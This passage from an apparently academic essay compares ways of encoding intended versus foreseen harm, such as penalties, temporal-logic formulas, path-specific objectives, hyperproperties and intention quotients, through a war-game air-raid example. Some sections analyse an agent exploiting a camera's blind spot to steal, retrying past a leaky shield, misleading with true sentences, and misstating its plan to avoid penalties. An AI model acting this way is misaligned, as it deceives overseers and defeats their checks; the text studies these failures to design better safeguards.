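Here $L$ stands for the true labels and $\tilde{L}$ for the reported ones. Suppose the shopkeeper refuses one time in ten, and the microphone detects 90 percent of refusals and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the cases without one. After a reported refusal, the probability that the shopkeeper really refused is $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) \approx 0.67$. Without a report, it is about 0.01.

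In the hardest test, a simulated robot arm worked with a drawer, a window, their locks and a cube. These are success rates averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Labels trusted | Belief over machine states | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Close the drawer and the window, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

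The model correctly judged whether the cube was in the drawer in 99.3 percent of images. It correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59 percent, less than the 64 percent it would have scored by always answering "no". The belief made up for many of these errors, partly because it incorporated facts such as a locked drawer being unable to open, but not when the task depended on recognizing that things were closed.

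One of their grid-world tasks requires the agent to visit a red, a blue and a green object in order and prohibits touching triangles. With 2 percent of the labels flipped, success fell from 0.95 to 0.70 for agents that trusted the labels and to 0.85 for those with a belief. These figures combine failures to finish with breaches, so they do not measure how often agents touched a triangle.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues note that their approach works best for propositions that are visually unambiguous. It also needs some correctly labelled runs to estimate the model's error rates. Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels and report results comparable to those with handcrafted machines. An image of a hand on a box looks the same whether or not the owner agreed, so the image alone can't show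 whether the act is theft.

### Why an optimizer favors what the labels miss

Wrong labels cause a different problem when they also determine the rewards in training. Random errors do little harm. If the labels miss thefts at random, regardless of how the courier robot steals, they only lower the average penalty. With a penalty of 50, they can miss five thefts out of six and still deter the robot.

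Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose the camera covers the whole shelf except one corner, where 1 percent of the thefts in the designer's test data happen. Stealing a box from that corner is always worth 20, while buying one is worth 12, so a robot that explores enough will learn to steal from there. The label then misses every theft the trained robot commits, even though it was 99 percent accurate in the designer's test. The robot can learn this without any concept of evasion, because training selects whatever has the highest return. Such a gap becomes more likely as the agent gets more options. If there are 200 ways to take a box and the label has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 87 percent.

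Shields and masks have the same blind corner, and a shield can also be vulnerable to random errors. If it misses one attempt in a hundred and blocked attempts carry no penalty, the robot can keep reaching for the box until it succeeds, which takes 100 attempts on average. Stealing increases its reward by 8, so the robot still comes out ahead if each attempt reduces its reward by less than 0.08. A penalty for each detected attempt would make the robot lose far more than it gained.

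When an act is defined partly by the actor's mental state, the designer can often predict what the label will miss. Suppose the courier benefits when customers believe that the second shop is closed, and the designer penalizes false sentences as a stand-in for lies. The courier then does best by misleading customers with true sentences. It could tell a customer "I saw nobody at the second shop today" without having looked.

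## Which encodings separate intended from foreseen harm

Supporters of double effect think an agent may sometimes cause deaths as a side effect, but never as a means. A designer who wants an artificial agent to follow this rule needs an encoding that treats the two cases differently even when the deaths are just as many and just as certain in both.

Suppose that a program plans air raids in a war game, and that victory is worth 100. It has three options:

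| Option | Deaths | Chance of victory | Chance of victory if nobody died | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid the houses | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Raid the factory | 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The raid on the houses helps only through the terror its deaths cause. The raid on the factory helps by cutting off the enemy's supplies, and its deaths contribute nothing. A program that maximizes expected value raids the houses. Someone who accepts double effect and thinks victory justifies ten unintended deaths wants the program to raid the factory.

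### Counting the deaths

With a penalty of $p$ per death, bombing the houses is worth $80 - 10p$, bombing the factory is worth $70 - 10p$, and doing nothing is worth 10. Bombing the houses is therefore worth 10 more than bombing the factory at any penalty. The program bombs the houses if $p$ is below 7 and does nothing if $p$ is above 7, so it never chooses the factory. A limit on expected deaths also fails. With a limit of five, the program does best by bombing the houses half the time.

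More elaborate rewards do no better if they depend only on whether people died and whether victory followed. Let $x$ be the reward for winning after ten deaths and $y$ the reward for losing after ten deaths. The raid on the houses then beats the raid on the factory by

$$(0.8x + 0.2y) - (0.7x + 0.3y) = 0.1\,(x - y)$$

The factory option scores higher only if, when ten people are killed, the program gets more reward for losing than for winning. Under such a reward, a raid that killed ten people and had no chance of success would score higher still.

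### Banning the target

The formula $\Box\neg\textit{bombs\_houses}$, enforced by a mask or by a penalty above 10, makes the program choose the factory. It works because, in this example, the target always shows whether the deaths are a means or a side effect. If the enemy had hidden a weapons workshop in one of the houses, the ban would forbid bombing it even if the neighbors' deaths were only a side effect. The ban also permits a raid on the factory timed for the change of shift, to kill workers and frighten the survivors out of returning. No ban on targets can distinguish the terror pilot from the strategic pilot when both bomb the same depot.

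A designer may still prefer such a ban because an observer can check compliance without knowing anyone's plan. But it prohibits a different kind of act, so its supporters have to defend it on its own merits.

### Harm first, goal later

A means has to come before its end, so a designer might try to catch intended harm by its place in the sequence:

$$\Diamond(\textit{deaths} \wedge \Diamond\,\textit{victory})$$

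The formula is true if people die and victory comes then or later. It matches both the successful raid on the houses and the successful raid on the factory, where ten people die in the explosion and the enemy runs out of supplies weeks afterward. With a penalty of $r$ for matching the pattern, the raid on the houses is worth $0.8(100 - r)$ and the raid on the factory is worth $0.7(100 - r)$. The raid on the houses is worth more than the raid on the factory until $r$ reaches 100, but doing nothing is the best option once $r$ exceeds 87.5.

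The pattern seems more promising in the usual trolley cases. If someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it, the man is hit before the five people on the track are safe. If someone diverts the trolley onto a side track, the five are safe before it reaches the one worker there. But this difference depends on when the labelling function marks the five as safe. If it does so only after the trolley has stopped, both cases match the pattern.

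The order of events is more useful for ruling out that a harm was a means to a goal. In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) describe the cause coming before the effect as a fundamental aspect of causal relations between events. Deaths that happen only after the victory therefore cannot have been a means to it, though the agent could still have wanted them for their own sake.

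### A label for "through harm"

The designer wants to penalize victory that comes *through* the deaths. Suppose a label *through_deaths* marks exactly those victories. If the raid on the houses never prevents a victory that would have come anyway, then 0.1 of its 0.8 chance of victory does not depend on the deaths, and the label applies with probability 0.7. A penalty of $r$ makes the raid worth $80 - 0.7r$, so the program chooses the factory once $r$ is above about 14.3.

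The formula $\Box\neg\textit{through\_deaths}$ is as simple as a formula can be, because the labelling function has already done all the difficult work. Carelli and colleagues study how a program could do that work for events in a trace. On their account, a property $C$ of the observed run is the cause of an effect $E$ if three conditions hold:

- Both $C$ and $E$ are true of the observed run.
- In the most similar possible runs where $C$ is false, $E$ is false too.
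- No narrower property than $C$ meets the first two conditions.

To apply this to the raids, the labeller compares each raid with similar runs in which nobody died. After a raid on the factory, victory still follows in those runs, so the deaths did not cause it. Victory usually does not follow a raid on the houses if nobody dies.

The labeller thus needs a model of every possible run, and someone has to decide which runs count as similar. Under the full definition, only the system's inputs can be causes, so for the raids the designer would have to model deaths as something that can vary separately from the bombs. The effect must also follow in every run with the same inputs, so if victory depends partly on luck, it has no cause unless the designer counts the luck as an input too. Carelli and colleagues prove that the automaton for a cause can grow exponentially with the size of the system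 and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, put the causal reasoning into the agent's objective. They were thinking mainly of systems that recommend articles or videos, which can get more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. Designers may want to prevent this without specifying which tastes people ought to have. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and an agent can easily do harm by influencing it on purpose.

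Their method divides the state into a delicate part $Z$ and the rest. It values an action $a$ by the utility it would bring if $Z$ developed as it would have done under some default action $\bar{a}$:

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\, Z_{\bar{a}})\,\big]$$

For the raids, let $Z$ be the deaths and let the default be to do nothing, so that nobody dies in the calculation.

1. *Raid the houses.* The bombs fall and nobody dies, so nobody is terrified. The chance of victory is 0.1 and the value is 10.
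2. *Raid the factory.* The factory is destroyed and nobody dies. The chance of victory is 0.7 and the value is 70.
3. *Do nothing.* The value is 10.

The program now chooses the factory. It gets no credit for victory that the deaths bring about, and it would get none for the deaths themselves even if its utility function rewarded them. If the default were instead to raid the houses, the calculation would take the deaths there as given, and doing nothing would be worth 80, as much as bombing the houses. The program would still gain nothing by causing those deaths.

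In causal diagrams, the method cuts every path from the action to the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no "instrumental control incentive" over that state, which means roughly that the agent cannot do better by influencing it. They interpret this to mean that the agent does not intend to affect the delicate state, following the account of intention in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under that account, if an agent acts to save five people and one other person dies as a result, the death is an unintended side effect. Ward and colleagues criticize the account for implying that agents can intend outcomes they do not believe they can influence, but their own definition has the same graphical criteria as a control incentive.

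#### The person on the path

In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent whose path-specific objective is calculated as if the person stayed on the path takes the long way.

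If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. This behavior fits double effect fairly well, since benefiting from an accident is different from arranging one. But the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

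The researchers' other test simulated a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift, so an agent can change people without having any incentive to do so.

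#### Side effects still need a price

The ten people in the factory die although the program has no incentive to kill them. The objective would give this raid the same value of 70 if it killed ten thousand. It would also rank the raid above a more careful one that killed nobody and won with probability 0.69. Double effect forbids the raid that kills ten thousand, because it requires the good effect to be proportionate to the harm. It probably also forbids choosing the original raid over the careful one, because Michael Walzer's version requires agents to accept some loss to keep side effects small.

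The designer can add a separate penalty of $c$ for each actual death:

| Option | Path-specific value | With penalty $c$ per death | With $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid the houses | 10 | $10 - 10c$ | −20 |
| Raid the factory | 70 | $70 - 10c$ | 40 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For any $c$ below 6 the program chooses the factory, and above 6 it does nothing. Any $c$ above 0.1 makes it rank the careful raid above the deadly one. This is much better than a penalty alone, which could not select the factory at any level. But the designer must again decide how bad a death is, and calling a state delicate was meant to avoid such decisions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord face the same choice when they set the margin by which good effects must outweigh bad ones. Their program also requires the margin to hold when the only good effect counted is one the agent intends.

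#### Why the history is not enough

Suppose the program raids the houses, ten people die and the enemy surrenders. In one version of the war game, the enemy's leaders had already decided that morning to surrender. In another, they surrendered because of the deaths. If the record omits the leaders' reasons, the two histories are identical. But the path-specific credit is 100 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it cannot be a function of the recorded history.

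A fuller record would help in this case. In general, though, the credit depends on a counterfactual run in which the bombs fall on the houses and nobody dies. About 800 of 1,000 raids on the houses end in victory, and about 100 of those victories would have come anyway, but a reward machine receives the same trace in all 800.

The designer can still write an ordinary reward that depends only on the action and gives 10 for bombing the houses, 70 for bombing the factory and 10 for doing nothing. But to find these numbers, the designer must first work out what the deaths contribute to victory.

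This is also the method's main practical difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot determine these path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. Designers can calculate the effects in a simulator, or approximate them by holding the delicate state fixed or predicting how it would develop by itself. This is easy in the raid example, because no one dies if there is no bombing.

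The designer must also draw the right diagram. If terror depends on destroyed houses instead of deaths in the diagram, cutting the path through deaths leaves the raid on the houses with its full value of 80. Dennis and Fisher's smart home had a similar problem because of how its designers divided up the consequences of switching on a light. The method also has the problem of closeness. If the enemy surrenders only because of a bomb's flash, the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender, and a raid on a city keeps its full value under the objective.

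### Rewards that depend on what could have happened

The modal tasks of Skalse and Abate are a more general way of making possibilities count. Besides a state and an action, a modal reward takes the environment's transition function $\tau$ as an input:

$$R^{\Diamond} : S \times A \times (S \times A \to \Delta(S)) \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Delta(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over states. In one of the paper's examples, the agent loses 1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start. Whether it can return from a state depends on $\tau$, not only on what the agent does next.

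A modal reward can reproduce the path-specific values for the raids. After each raid, it sets the number of deaths in the resulting state to zero and uses $\tau$ to calculate the chance of victory from that altered state. This gives 0.1 for the houses and 0.7 for the factory. The calculation assumes that the state lists deaths separately from damage to buildings. In longer tasks, transition probabilities may not be enough, because path-specific effects can depend on facts about individual runs that no experiment reveals.

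Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment. Here, this means that the rewards of 10, 70 and 10 are right for one war, but the designer has to recalculate them if the next enemy is harder to frighten or can replace the factory in a day. A modal reward adjusts by itself once it has the new transition function. Skalse and Abate propose developing algorithms for modal tasks, but they only outline a general one.

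### Comparing several runs

Another approach is to judge the whole set of runs that a policy can produce. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced *hyperproperties* in their work on computer security. As *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) summarizes, an ordinary trace property is a set of traces, or runs, and a system has the property if all of its traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, and a system has it if its set of traces is one of those sets. A hyperproperty can therefore require that certain runs be possible, or that two runs be related in some way.

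*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) adds quantifiers over traces to linear temporal logic. In the resulting logic, HyperLTL, $\forall\tau$ means "along all traces" and $\exists\tau$ means "along some trace". Each proposition carries a subscript for the trace it describes. This makes it possible to write down a test that separates the two pilots who bomb the same depot:

$$\forall\tau_1\,\exists\tau_2.\;\; \Diamond(\textit{bombs}_{\tau_1} \wedge \textit{civilians}_{\tau_1}) \to \big(\Box(\textit{depot}_{\tau_1} \leftrightarrow \textit{depot}_{\tau_2}) \wedge \Box\neg\textit{civilians}_{\tau_2} \wedge \Diamond\,\textit{bombs}_{\tau_2}\big)$$

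Whenever the pilot bombs in a run with civilians present, the pilot must also bomb in at least one run with the same depot and no civilians. The strategic pilot passes this test, but the terror pilot fails because it turns back when there are no civilians. A pilot who wants both to kill the civilians and to destroy the depot, and would bomb for either reason alone, also passes. The designer can catch this pilot by adding an ordinary temporal rule against bombing civilians where there is no depot.

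If the test requires the pilot to bomb in some matching run without civilians, a terror pilot who bombs an empty depot once by mistake passes. The strategic pilot fails if no such run is possible. If the test instead requires the pilot to bomb in every such run, one mistake is no longer enough for the terror pilot to pass, but the terror pilot passes automatically if there are no such runs. No formula of this kind can separate the two pilots if the set of runs leaves out the situations where they would act differently.

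Researchers have recently begun to train agents on HyperLTL formulas. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) gives an example with a robot firefighter and a robot medic on a 3-by-3 grid. The medic must rescue two victims but may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire there, and the two must stay close together. For every path the firefighter might take, there must be a path for the medic that meets these conditions. The method learns the medic's path as a function of the firefighter's. It also replaces "true" and "false" with a number that measures the margin by which the formula holds, and uses that number as the reward. For an "always" formula, the number is the score at the worst step.

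In *HyPOLE*, Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to agents that act separately and see only part of their surroundings. They tested it on combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II and on a wildfire task. In a small worked example, a requirement holds with probability 1 under "for every path of one, some path of the other", and with probability 0.75 under "for every pair of paths".

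Neither project concerns intention, and their methods would not test for it if a designer applied them directly to the formula about the pilots. In both, each trace variable stands for a different agent with its own policy, so the algorithm could satisfy the formula by training one pilot to bomb the crowded depot and another to bomb the empty one. A test of intention needs the *same* pilot in both situations, so the designer would have to force the two policies to be identical.

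### Measuring intention afterward

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from an event that has already happened, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. They ask how close the car's policy $\pi$ came to making the event as likely as possible. If $P_{\pi}$ is the probability of the event under that policy, and $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set could achieve, the *intention quotient* and the *scope of agency* in a state are

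$$\rho = \frac{P_{\pi} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}, \qquad \sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}$$

A quotient near 1 counts as evidence of intention only if the scope is large enough for the agent's choices to have mattered. Over a whole run, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to states with larger scope.

In their simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. The researchers then varied the road, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Across 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, which met their standard for evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. Another driving policy had a quotient of 0.14. A third had a quotient of about 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the method reached no verdict.

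This method works well for telling an accident from an attack, but not a side effect from a means. If the event in the raid example is "ten people die", doing nothing makes its probability 0 and either raid makes it 1. Both raids therefore have a quotient of 1 and a scope of 1, which is the strongest possible evidence of intention under this method. If the comparison set includes only the two raids, the scope is 0 and the quotient is undefined.

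*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a later thesis, defines the quotient for a formula instead of a set of states. With "victory and ten deaths" as the formula, the houses score 1 and the factory scores $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$, so this definition doesn't separate the two cases either.

More scenarios might separate intended from foreseen harm. Suppose the program could also bomb the factory at night, when it is empty, with the same chance of victory. A program with the goal of avoiding deaths would wait for night, and its quotient for the deaths would fall to 0. A program with the goal of spreading terror would still bomb the houses. But a program that gave no weight to the workers' deaths might bomb by day and appear to intend them.

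Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only that their method provides incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it has no access to the agent's beliefs. The method also requires an accurate model of the environment and the agent's policy in a form a model checker can use.

### Putting the plan in the record

For some programs, the examiner can skip all this. Belief-desire-intention agents, an older design from symbolic AI, store their intentions explicitly and choose actions to carry them out. Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that anyone can read such an agent's intentions in its code. A designer could add the proposition *plans\_deaths* to the trace and forbid any raid while it is true:

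$$\Box\neg(\textit{bombs} \wedge \textit{plans\_deaths})$$

The terror pilot and the strategic pilot would then have different traces even on the shared mission.

Modern learned agents do not usually store intentions in this form, but those built on language models often write out a plan before they act. As of 2026, these plans are useful evidence about an agent's reasons, but they may be incomplete or may not describe what produced the action.

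Training on the program's stated plans could make them less reliable as evidence of intent. If the war-game program loses reward whenever its plan mentions deaths as a means, it can bomb the houses and write that the aim is to block a road. That raid still earns 80, against 70 for destroying the factory, so the program earns more by misstating its aim than by choosing the factory. A plan is better evidence when it controls the action. If a separate component receives only the instruction "destroy the factory" and carries it out with no access to the houses' location, the program can't describe one raid and carry out the other. It could still choose the factory for the sake of the deaths there.

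The encodings compare as follows:

| Encoding | Result in the raid example | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or limit on deaths | Houses or nothing, or a mixture of the two | How many people die | Whether their deaths are a means |
| Ban on bombing houses | Factory | The outward type of target | Terror raids on other targets, and two pilots with the same target |
| "Deaths, then victory" | Houses or nothing | That harm after the goal was not a means to it | Foreseen harm that comes first |
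| Label "victory through deaths" | Factory | Harm as a means, if the labeller has a causal model | Harm that the agent wants for its own sake |
| Path-specific objective | Factory | Any incentive to cause the deaths | The number of side-effect deaths, without a separate penalty |
| Modal reward | Factory | What would probably follow if nobody died | Facts about individual runs that transition probabilities leave open |
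| Hyperproperty | Depends on the runs compared | Different behavior when the civilians are gone | Situations outside the set of runs |
| Intention quotient | Same score for both raids | How nearly the agent maximized the chance of the deaths | Whether certain deaths were a means or a side effect |
| Stated plan in the trace | Factory, if the plan is accurate | The agent's reasons, as recorded | Reasons that the plan leaves out or disguises |
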